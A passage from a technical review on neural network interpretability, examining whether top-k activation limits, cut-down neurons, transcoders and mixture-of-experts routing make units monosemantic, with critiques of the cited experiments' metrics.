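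Most of the increase in perplexity over the dense model may come from something other than the small k. In the eight-layer model with 1,024 units, raising k from 64 to 512 only reduced perplexity from 16.13 to 15.81, still well above the dense model's 14.67. One possible reason is that an activation function such as ReLU also removes negative values, which an ordinary hidden state can contain.

### What the two entropies measure

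Takahashi and colleagues measured selectivity with two kinds of entropy. For token entropy, they calculated the share p_d of a unit's total activation that falls on each token d in the vocabulary. The entropy is

−Σ p_d log p_d

A unit's entropy is zero if the unit responds to only one token and highest if its activation is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. In the 24-layer dense models, the average entropy was about 9.4 in the first layers and mostly between 8 and 9 later. In the top-k models, it was between 6 and 7, then rose sharply in the two dense layers at the end. That rise within a single model is good evidence that the top-k limit lowers the entropy, although the last layers are also the closest to the output.

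If the logarithms are natural, a unit that responded equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens would have an entropy between 6 and 7. An average unit of the top-k models is therefore far from representing a single word. It could still have a single meaning, because token entropy doesn't measure whether the tokens are related. A unit for past-tense verbs would have high token entropy, while a unit that responded only to "dog", "1987" and a closing bracket would have very low entropy.

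The comparison with the dense models has another weakness. The entropy formula requires non-negative activations, but ordinary hidden states contain many negative values. The dense models' entropies therefore depend on how the researchers handled those values, and they don't explain how they did so.

Semantic entropy is meant to measure whether a unit's preferred tokens are related. The researchers selected the tokens for which the unit's average activation was above a threshold and calculated the similarity between each pair's embeddings. They then sorted the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity, gave more weight to pairs of common tokens, and calculated the entropy of the distribution. The average entropy was about 4.3 bits in the dense models and between 3.0 and 3.7 bits in the top-k models.

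This entropy measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If a unit responds to five unrelated tokens and all the pairs are equally dissimilar, they fall into one bin and the entropy is close to zero. A unit that responds to many words for animals, some more closely related than others, can score much higher. Short lists also score low because they have few pairs. Five tokens form only ten, so the entropy can't exceed about 3.3 bits whatever the tokens mean. The lower scores of the top-k models may partly reflect shorter lists.

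### Steering with one unit

Takahashi and colleagues also tested the effect of single units on the model's output. They chose units with low semantic entropy and labelled each by hand from the tokens that activated it most strongly. They then increased one unit's activation at every position while the model continued a story. With the "science" unit increased, the model wrote about scientists, and with the "number" unit, it wrote little except number words. With the "work" unit, it wrote about a power plant and its engines, which suggests that the label was too simple.

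Single units can therefore have a strong and recognisable effect on the output. But as with the football codes of Tamkin and colleagues, such an effect doesn't rule out the unit having other meanings. The published examples cover only four units, which the researchers chose because they seemed selective.

Early in training, the "work" unit responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly every layer. A hidden state with a top-k limit can apparently keep one meaning in the same coordinate from layer to layer, at least for this example.

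### A limit during training only

A top-k limit produced a much smaller improvement when it applied only during training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on TinyStories, running each prediction twice, once normally and once with only a few attention units and neurons switched on. Extra trained weights determined which ones stayed on. The loss was the sum of the two prediction errors. After training, the researchers removed the limit and the extra weights.

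Ferrao and colleagues had a language model describe each neuron and predict its activations from the description. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.41 without a limit and 0.46 with k = 2, the only limited model they scored. The circuit for a simple grammatical task had 79 connections without a limit and 30 with k = 2. But circuit sizes showed no steady trend as k went from 8 to 1, and perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.5 and 7.

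This score isn't on the same scale as the Sparse Transformer's 0.866, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The improvement may have been small partly because the researchers didn't widen the layers, and partly because the normal half of the loss still rewarded the model for using its neurons in dense combinations.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) combined a top-k limit with another way to make a network more interpretable, which is to restrict the connections between units. They trained language models on Python code and set most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. At many points in the network, they also kept only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values.

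They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the smallest circuit that could perform a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They then varied the limit on activations while keeping the number of weights fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between circuit size and the model's loss, but too much made it worse. The smallest possible k therefore may not give the most interpretable network, although circuit size doesn't measure the number of meanings per unit.

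Gao and colleagues report that sparse weights also allowed more units to be active before the units became polysemantic. This is plausible because a unit with few connections can't easily combine many unrelated inputs. This finding means that the number of active units alone doesn't determine how selective they are.

Some units remained selective across the whole training set. One was positive inside strings with double quotation marks, negative inside strings with single ones, and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as a particularly clean example and say that others were less clean. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that layers with thousands of units are still too narrow.

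### Competition in vision networks

The main earlier test on images has similar limits. In *DISCOVER*, Panousis and Chatzis (2023) divided the neurons of image classifiers into blocks and let only one neuron in each block be active. That neuron was chosen at random, with stronger neurons more likely to be picked. With 16 neurons in each block, 48 of the 768 neurons in a layer (about 6 per cent) were active, compared with about 98 per cent in the ordinary network. Classification accuracy fell only from 72.2 to 71.1 per cent.

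Panousis and Chatzis matched each neuron in the last feed-forward layer with a description and compared the descriptions with the names of the image classes. With descriptions chosen from 20,000 common words, the average similarity rose from 0.613 to 0.646, where 1 is a perfect match. In another test, the average share of neurons given exactly the right class name rose from 78.0 to 78.3 per cent. That test used the final classification neurons, each of which has a known class, so it provides little evidence about whether competition makes hidden neurons monosemantic.

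An image of a white dog shows that neurons aren't necessarily easy to interpret just because few are active. With eight active neurons per block, the second most active had the label "a cucumber plant". With 16, most of the strongest labels concerned white fur or white feathers, but one was "egret". Some of these neurons may respond to white things in general and have poor labels. The layer was also no wider than before, so any extra specialisation had to come from the same number of neurons.

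In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) applied top-k to each unit separately. Each unit scans the whole image, and the limit keeps only the positions where that unit responds most strongly. This made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture. But the units didn't compete with one another, so the experiment doesn't test whether a limit on active units gives each one a single meaning.

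### Width, data and weak responses

The Sparse Transformer is the strongest evidence against the claim by Bricken and colleagues that sparse architectures can't give monosemantic neurons. Its neurons are far more predictable than those of a dense model with the same loss. But their argument, which is based on loss, is strongest when a layer has too few units, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be plenty for modeling children's stories.

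Researchers could test this with the other models in the collection. If the loss argument is right, the model with 256 neurons per layer and k = 8 should have more polysemantic neurons than the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and the same k. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, but they give interpretability scores for only one top-k model, so their results don't show how the score changes with k or whether a small k helps in a narrow layer.

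The simple data may also make neurons look more selective. TinyStories repeats many stock phrases, and some neurons match one of them closely. One responds to "made sure", typically after a character has learned a lesson, and another to "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing". A neuron that seems to have one meaning in these stories might respond to something unrelated in a newspaper or a legal contract. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* found that neurons can specialise without any limit on how many are active when the data fall into clear clusters. However, the dense model of the same width scored only 0.667 after training on the same stories, so simple data can't explain the whole difference.

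Even if every neuron were monosemantic, the rest of the network would still have superposition. Each feed-forward layer of the Sparse Transformer adds its output to a hidden state of 256 numbers. The output vectors of 8,192 neurons cannot all be orthogonal in that space, so the next layer still has to separate their contributions.

The score may also be high because the top-k step deletes weak responses. A dense neuron might respond strongly to one theme and weakly to many others. If the limit removed only the weak responses, the neuron would become easier to describe even if training hadn't made it more specialised. The comparison at equal width can't distinguish this effect from specialisation during training, because Korznikov and colleagues scored the dense neurons with all their weak responses included.

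## Ordinary neurons cut down to their strongest responses

Applying the top-k step to a model trained without it is one way to separate the two explanations, because the step can't change what the neurons have learned. If the neurons look much more specific with it applied, a high interpretability score for a top-k model is weak evidence that training made its neurons specialise.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) took ordinary language models and, on each token, kept the ten most active feed-forward neurons in a layer and set the rest to zero. The table gives the average automated interpretability scores for a middle layer of two models.

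| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with random weights, no cut | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Trained neurons, no cut | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Trained neurons, ten strongest per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |

Cutting neurons down to their strongest responses closes about 85 per cent of the gap in scores between neurons and latents. However, each score has a margin of roughly ±0.25, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Neurons with random weights also score surprisingly well, so a large part of every score does not come from learning.

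The deleted responses carried some information. The ten remaining neurons explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24 per cent in Llama. The accuracy of simple classifiers that predict properties such as sentiment from Gemma's neurons fell from 0.827 to 0.768, below the 0.798 they reached with random weights and no cut.

One of the researchers also examined the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 uncut neurons, 50 cut neurons and 50 latents, without knowing which kind of unit each was. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 of the uncut neurons, 18 of the cut neurons and 15 of the latents. The cut rarely changes a neuron's ten strongest texts, so the difference between 14 and 18 is probably because the two samples contained different neurons. Most neurons had no clear pattern even in the texts that activated them most strongly.

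Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a larger remaining gap. Keeping only the most active neurons on each token made them easier to describe, but they still scored well below autoencoder latents. The researchers tested each unit on 100 passages that did not activate it and 100 that did, taking ten from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength. Including so many weak responses may have lowered the neurons' scores, though the two studies also used different autoencoders.

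### Splitting a neuron by sign

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoders with ordinary neurons cut down to their strongest responses. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced transcoders as an alternative to studying neurons directly.

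The neurons in this comparison are gated. If g and u are a neuron's two weighted sums, its activation is

a = σ(g) × u

where σ is a smooth version of ReLU. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 6. If g = 3 and u = −2, it is about −6, and if g = −3, it is close to zero whatever the value of u. A strong activation can therefore be positive or negative, and the two signs push the layer's output in opposite directions.

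The signs also correspond to different inputs. For large g, the activation is roughly g × u. If the two weight vectors have similar lengths and are at right angles, as they approximately are in these models, the strongest positive activations come from inputs along W_gate + W_up and the strongest negative ones from inputs along W_gate − W_up. These two directions are also at right angles, so a neuron can easily have a different meaning for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count the two signs as separate units, which gives a Gemma 3 4B layer with 10,240 neurons 20,480 half-neurons. They keep the strongest 32, 64 or 128 on each token and recommend a k of around 50 or 64.

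Keeping only the strongest neuron responses, with no other change, reproduces the output of Gemma's layers very badly. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct each layer's cut output, the model's predictions were closer to the original ones than when transcoders replaced the layers. A linear map can't restore information the cut removed, so the strongest responses must contain much of what the predictions depend on.

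### Strong responses and weaker ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) to measure how specific the half-neurons were. A language model sees text excerpts that activate unit A and others that activate unit B, then decides which unit a new excerpt activates. Guessing would be right half the time. Anthropic warns that the test measures only one notion of interpretability.

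Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 500 trials per setting, with ten excerpts per unit. When they showed the ten strongest excerpts, half-neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. When they took one excerpt from each tenth of a unit's activations, the half-neurons did noticeably worse than the transcoder features. All the excerpts came from activations that survived the top-k cut, so cutting a layer to its strongest neurons doesn't make those neurons as selective as their strongest excerpts suggest.

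Polysemantic units can also score well on the sorting test. If unit A responds to dogs and violins and unit B to tax law, a passage about violins clearly belongs to A. If a unit has three equally common meanings and the ten excerpts are a random sample, the new excerpt's meaning appears among them 98 per cent of the time. With ten equally common meanings, it still appears 65 per cent of the time. A clear drop in accuracy therefore suggests that a unit has many meanings, or that its weaker responses have no recognisable theme.

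The responses of at least some neurons have themes. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the 4,096 strongest positive activations of neuron 5039 in a sample of text and found separate groups, including ones for "red", for "transparent" and "clear", for "display", and for "redirect". They also sorted the strongest activations of each of 50 random neurons into 16 groups, based on which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model given examples from two of a neuron's groups assigned a new example to the correct group 93 per cent of the time.

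These groups did not come from extremely weak responses. The sample had a million tokens, so 4,096 activations are about as many as an average half-neuron would keep with k = 84. But the method always looks for 16 groups, so it can't show how many meanings a neuron has. A colour neuron's activations might split into red, blue and green groups, which a judge could tell apart even though the neuron had a single meaning.

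Several such neurons together can be more specific than any one of them. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", neuron 5039 is active alongside one that responds to colours in general and one that responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of the three responds only to "red", but "red" is what they have in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a transcoder feature whose strongest examples all contained "red", and whose output vector was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' vectors. They call this weak evidence that the model represents "red" in superposition. It is only one example, but it shows how a combinatorial code could work in an ordinary language model.

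Many other transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In layer 22, these copies made up 9 per cent of one transcoder's features but 64 per cent of its activations. A copy was typically active on about a third of the inputs that activated its neuron. Part of the advantage of learned features may therefore come from being active less often, rather than from representing new directions.

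### Pairs of words

Neurons do much worse on specific word pairs, such as "social security" or "prime factors". For each of 1,500 common pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best distinguished the pair from either word without the other. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair. The text contained it for 75.6 per cent of the pairs when they used transcoder features, and for none when they used half-neurons.

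This gap depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 per cent for one kind of transcoder, 2.6 per cent for a plain top-k transcoder and 0.6 per cent for half-neurons. So learning a wide set of sparse features doesn't guarantee a feature for each pair.

A neuron can also respond to one of these pairs and still fail the check, for example if it responds to "social security" at half strength and to something else at full strength. The best single neuron in each layer ranked a text with the pair above one without it 85 to 89 per cent of the time, and eight neurons together did so 98 to 99 per cent of the time. The layer therefore represents the pairs through several neurons at once.

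Width may be part of the reason, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 pairs common enough to test, more than the number of neurons in a layer. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with about nine times as many neurons per layer, the strongest text contained the pair in 20.1 per cent of cases. For broader properties such as sentiment or programming language, the best single neuron detected the property at least as well as the best transcoder feature in all eight models they compared.

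### Choosing neurons by their effect

Arora and colleagues chose the neurons in their verb-agreement circuit by each neuron's effect on the output rather than its activation. With all other neurons fixed at their average activation, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form. The same task required at least as many autoencoder latents.

They then traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 neurons with large contributions, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

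So ordinary neurons can have clear and consistent roles within a task. But as with the earlier steering experiments, this doesn't rule out that they have other meanings too, especially since all the questions were about state capitals. The 23 neurons were also the ones that made sense to the researchers, and they made up less than a tenth of the neurons with large contributions.

### Scoring the whole range

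The choice of test passages can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on 100 passages about red things and activation 1 on 900 passages about other topics. Its description is "red". A language model uses this description to predict whether the neuron is active on each passage in a test set with equal numbers of active and silent passages, and it correctly labels all the silent ones as silent.

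| How the test picks active passages | Share about red things | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten strongest | 100% | 1.00 |
| In proportion to squared activation | 74% | 0.87 |
| In proportion to activation | 36% | 0.68 |
| All active passages equally likely | 10% | 0.55 |

The same neuron looks perfectly monosemantic on the first test but scores barely better than chance on the last. Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real autoencoder latents. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were precise but missed many weaker activations, which a test on only the strongest examples would not have revealed. Showing the describing model a wider range of examples helped, but made some descriptions too broad to be useful.

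Strong responses change the layer's output more, so it is reasonable to give them more weight when explaining that output. But to count the features a unit helps represent, a test should sample all of its non-zero activations evenly and report the results separately for each level of strength. This is easier in a top-k layer than in an ordinary gated one, where almost every neuron has some tiny activation on every token and the researcher must decide which activations to count.

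Sampling alone doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because a score of 0.55 is the same whether the other 900 passages share one topic or cover 50. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele et al., 2026) describes a way to find the number of groups from the data. For each strong activation of a neuron in a vision model, the method calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, then groups activations with similar causes. The images that most strongly activated one neuron fell into several unrelated groups, so even the strongest activations aren't always monosemantic. A person or a language model still has to check whether the groups differ in meaning, because a network might detect dogs' faces and dogs' tails through different units.

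### Neurons that never had to compete

These experiments show that deleting weak responses can raise interpretability scores without changing the neurons. They don't show how much of the Sparse Transformer's high score comes from this effect. The gain of about 0.06 that Ye and colleagues measured is much smaller than the 0.2 gap between the top-k model and the dense model of the same width, but the two measurements used different models, texts and scoring methods.

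An ordinary network learns while all its neurons can contribute, so it can put useful information into weak responses, which a later cut discards. In a model trained with the limit, such as those of Takahashi and colleagues, the k active units have to carry all the information that their layer passes on. Training could give each unit a single meaning. It could also move the meanings that an ordinary neuron has at low strength into strong responses, which would make the units' strongest responses more polysemantic than those of cut neurons.

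Korznikov and colleagues released their models, so one could test the effect of the cut directly by keeping only the eight strongest of the dense model's 8,192 neurons per layer on each token and scoring the neurons again. If the score rose from 0.667 to nearly 0.866, the cut alone could explain the difference between the two models. If it rose only slightly, training under the limit must have changed what the neurons respond to.

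## Mixture-of-experts models: top-k choice among sub-networks

Many of the largest language models train under a hard top-k limit that applies to whole sub-networks instead of single neurons. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with published designs were all mixture-of-experts models.

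The router is usually a single matrix. It computes a score for each expert as a weighted sum of the token's hidden state x, and a softmax turns the scores into shares gᵢ. The k experts with the largest shares run, and the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. With k = 2 and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts run with weights of 0.64 and 0.24. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

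Unlike a unit in an ordinary top-k layer, an expert can add vectors in different directions for different inputs, so it is under less pressure to specialise. In the open model OLMoE, for example, each expert has 1,024 neurons, with no top-k limit among them. One group of neurons could process C++ preprocessor directives and another the names of spices. The expert would then be polysemantic even if each of its neurons had a single meaning, so findings about experts can't be assumed to hold for their neurons, or vice versa.

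### Toy experts with less superposition

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress and rebuild inputs with 100 possible features. Each expert reduces the input to m numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). A router chooses k experts and adds up their weighted reconstructions. Each network had 20 hidden dimensions in total.

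| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts active | Dimensions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Chaudhari and colleagues measured superposition by dividing the sum of an expert's squared weights by m, the number of dimensions. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to the sum, so the result is roughly the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The dense network had the highest value, which fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose.

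The dense network also had the lowest loss at every feature frequency. Its loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, and the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. One likely reason is that the dense network uses all 20 dimensions on every input. If ten features are present, the network with four experts has to reconstruct them all from five numbers.

The trend from four to 20 experts is less certain than the difference from the dense network. The formula for several experts weights each expert's value by p and divides the total by k. This gives a proper average if p is the probability that the expert runs, because those probabilities sum to k. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe p as the average rescaled router weight, and those weights sum to one. Under that definition, the measure would fall as k rises from 1 to 2 to 5, even if the amount of superposition in the experts stayed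 the same.

The paper uses "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, and states that neurons can stay polysemantic when features don't interfere. An expert's hidden values in these networks don't pass through an activation function, so when an expert has several, the individual coordinates have no more special meaning than those of a word embedding. The experiment is therefore evidence that routing reduces overlap between features, but not that it gives each neuron a single meaning.

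Even by this definition, many experts had no monosemantic features. In 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature represented without superposition, 387 had one, and 152 had two or more.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a design that removes superposition completely. It assumes that no input has more than three of the 100 features and gives every possible set of three its own expert, which takes 161,700 experts. Each expert has enough dimensions to represent its three features separately. Because each feature belongs to 4,851 experts, the choice of expert identifies a combination of features, and only the dimensions within an expert represent single features.

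### Probing neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested neurons in real language models on 58 concepts, such as nouns, function calls in code and denominators in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they chose the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. They trained a simple classifier on that neuron's activation and measured the classifier's F1 score on new tokens. They repeated the test with up to 64 neurons.

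They compared six dense models, ranging from OLMo-1B to Pythia 12B, with six mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts active | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 2,880 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 6 | 1,536 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 4 | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 768 |

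In the mixture-of-experts models, a classifier that used a single neuron often had a near-perfect F1 score. Dense models did worse, though the gap was smaller when the classifier could use more neurons. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts generally had higher scores. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

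However, the test favours models with many experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer and kept the best result. They could choose from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 feed-forward blocks in OLMo-7B, one per layer. The same bias affects the trend across mixture-of-experts models, since Qwen3 has 6,144 experts to search and Mixtral has 256. OLMoE also has about six times as many neurons per layer as OLMo-7B, and wider layers can have more selective neurons even without a top-k limit.

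The test also included only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so routing may have already separated some tokens with the concept from those without it. The samples had equal numbers of each before this filtering, but not necessarily afterwards. If 90 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95. A better comparison would count a neuron's activation as zero on unrouted tokens and search equal numbers of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model's neurons also detect some word pairs that dense models' neurons miss, which supports the same conclusion, but that model also had far wider layers.

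Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts, using the texts in which each expert's weighted output was largest. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects.

Strong examples can mislead. One expert was described as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 example texts contained "i.e.", but it also responded to the beginnings of words such as "jungle" and to parts of file paths and web addresses.

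### What the router sends to an expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether the features that lead the router to choose an expert share a topic. They used sparse autoencoder latents as the features in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. An expert runs if its score exceeds the k-th highest score among the other experts. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would shrink the gap between those two scores, and gave the most weight to latents that mattered specifically when the expert ran.

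They took the 20 best latents for each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 latents should fall into one cluster if the expert had one topic, and into about 16.6 clusters if they were random. In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both preprocessor directives and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

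One cluster per expert is probably too strict a standard, because in both models an expert processes an eighth of the tokens on average. If 50 equally common topics each had a fixed set of experts, every expert would cover about six topics. The measured values are about halfway between six and the number expected by chance, so routing depends only partly on topic.

The method may also make experts look more mixed than they are, because it assigns each latent to only one expert. If four experts all process medical text, they must divide the medical latents and may fill their lists with less relevant ones. But other evidence also suggests that routing depends on many features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier limited to the strongest latent on each token predicted the chosen experts with an F1 score of 0.28, while one allowed 128 latents reached 0.79.

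Lasy and colleagues also tested the description method of Herbst and colleagues on a broader range of text, where the average F1 score was only 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the new test had stricter rules and only 15 per cent of its examples were positive, compared with half in the original. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on the new test and 0.67 on the original. Still, an expert can look like a specialist on the inputs where it contributes most yet have many other roles elsewhere, as the strongest responses of single neurons also suggest.

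### Why unrelated features share an expert

One explanation that Lasy and colleagues give is that the router can reduce interference by sending unrelated features to the same expert. A token is rarely about both spices and preprocessor directives, so an expert seldom has to process both at once. "French" and "legal" may occur together much more often, and would then compete for the same neurons if one expert handled both. There is less pressure than in a one-hot layer to group features with similar predictions, because an expert can produce a different output for each feature.

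Their other explanation is load balancing. Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest poorly trained. Developers therefore often add a loss term

N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average share the router gives it. Suppose there are four experts, k = 1 and the router is always certain. If a batch contains only code and all of it goes to a code expert, the term is 4. If the tokens are spread evenly, it is 1. A router trained on such batches learns to scatter code across all the experts. But if the batch has equal amounts of code, law, poetry and recipes, the term is also 1 with one expert for each subject.

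In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models that balanced the load across experts either within small groups of sequences or across the whole training batch. With small groups, experts processed similar shares of the tokens in every subject, and no expert received more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, the shares differed clearly between subjects, and many experts received more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens.

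Balancing across the whole batch also reduced perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04 in a 3.4-billion-parameter model. Balancing over equally small groups of tokens drawn at random from the whole batch worked just as well, so the variety of the tokens mattered more than their number.

This is strong evidence that load balancing can prevent experts from specialising by subject, but it can't explain mixed experts in every model. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances across the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 uses a method with no balancing loss. Running the 20-latent test on such models would help separate the two explanations. If their experts were just as mixed, interference would be more plausible.

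The router's simplicity may also contribute. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that because the router is linear, similar hidden states must get similar scores. Very different states can also get the same scores if they differ only in directions that the router ignores. They also prove, for a simplified model, that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever direction all the hidden states share. If every token in a small batch comes from a legal text, that direction may well include information about the legal subject matter.

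### Mixed experts with more selective neurons

The toy models and the routing results are compatible, because the features in an expert can be unrelated and still overlap little inside it. Lasy and colleagues make this point about the toy experts, and suggest that separating features that occur together lets a mixed expert work well.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in six large models. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25 per cent for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent.

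Part of this difference comes from routing, since a neuron contributes nothing when its expert doesn't run. To allow for that, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, but picked at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average. So a given kind of text tends to rely on the same neurons within an expert as well as the same experts.

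Many experts had more than their share of neurons for one subject, and the router tended to send them more text on it, though most experts were not devoted to a single subject. This tendency was much stronger in Qwen3 than in the older Qwen1.5. The difference is consistent with the load-balancing explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The evidence suggests that neurons inside mixed experts are more selective, but it doesn't establish that each has a single meaning. These neurons are specific to broad kinds of text, so one that matters only for medicine could still respond to bones, dosages and hospital names.

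Combinations of experts can also be more specific than single experts. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in nine successive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same sequence of experts often had related meanings, even across languages. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences, so many groups would be narrow even if the experts had no recognisable roles. But different words from several languages were grouped together, which suggests that the sequence carries meaning that a single choice doesn't.

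### Few, large experts

Each expert in gpt-oss-20b serves many features, which is unsurprising because a layer has only 32 experts, while the autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues used for this model have 131,072 latents per layer. Even if each latent belonged to just one expert, the average expert would have 4,096 of them. Polysemantic experts are therefore weak evidence about a top-k layer with thousands of small units, but they do show that hard competition alone doesn't give the competing units single meanings.

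Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used much smaller experts in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Their model has eight layers with 1,024 experts each, and every expert is a single neuron with one input direction and one output direction. They trained it on Wikipedia articles and looked at the ten words that each expert's output promoted most strongly.

About 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts were associated with words from one clear category, such as European capitals or words for earlier and later times. Another 8 per cent seemed to turn one kind of input into another kind of output, and 12 per cent handled very common tokens and fragments. The remaining 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak nonetheless call the experts "monosemantic by construction" because each reads and writes along one direction. An ordinary neuron with one weighted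 sum also does this, yet it can respond to many unrelated features.

Making experts as small as neurons was not enough to make most of them monosemantic. The result looks much worse than the Sparse Transformer's, where all 20 neurons inspected by hand had a clear theme. But Korznikov and colleagues judged those neurons by the inputs that activated them, whereas Ternovtsii and Bilak judged experts by the words they promoted. An expert that responds only to the start of a quotation could still promote a very mixed list of words. The Sparse Transformer also had eight times as many units per layer and modelled much simpler text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the router.

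## Top-k and L1 sparse autoencoders compared

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with a hard top-k limit and with a soft L1 penalty, often on the same activations. Comparing the two shows which effects come from the hard limit rather than from sparsity in general.

### The two objectives

Both kinds compute latents z from an activation vector x and rebuild it as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. They keep z sparse in different ways:

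| | L1 autoencoder | Top-k autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) | z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) |
| Training loss | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Chosen in advance | λ, the cost of activity | k, the number of active latents |
| Active latents | Vary between inputs | At most k on every input |

Suppose x contains a feature with strength 5, and one latent with activation z represents it with an output vector of length 1. A top-k autoencoder brings its loss, (5 − z)², to zero with z = 5. An L1 autoencoder with penalty weight λ = 2 instead minimises (5 − z)² + 2z, which is lowest at z = 4, so the reconstructed feature is a fifth too weak.

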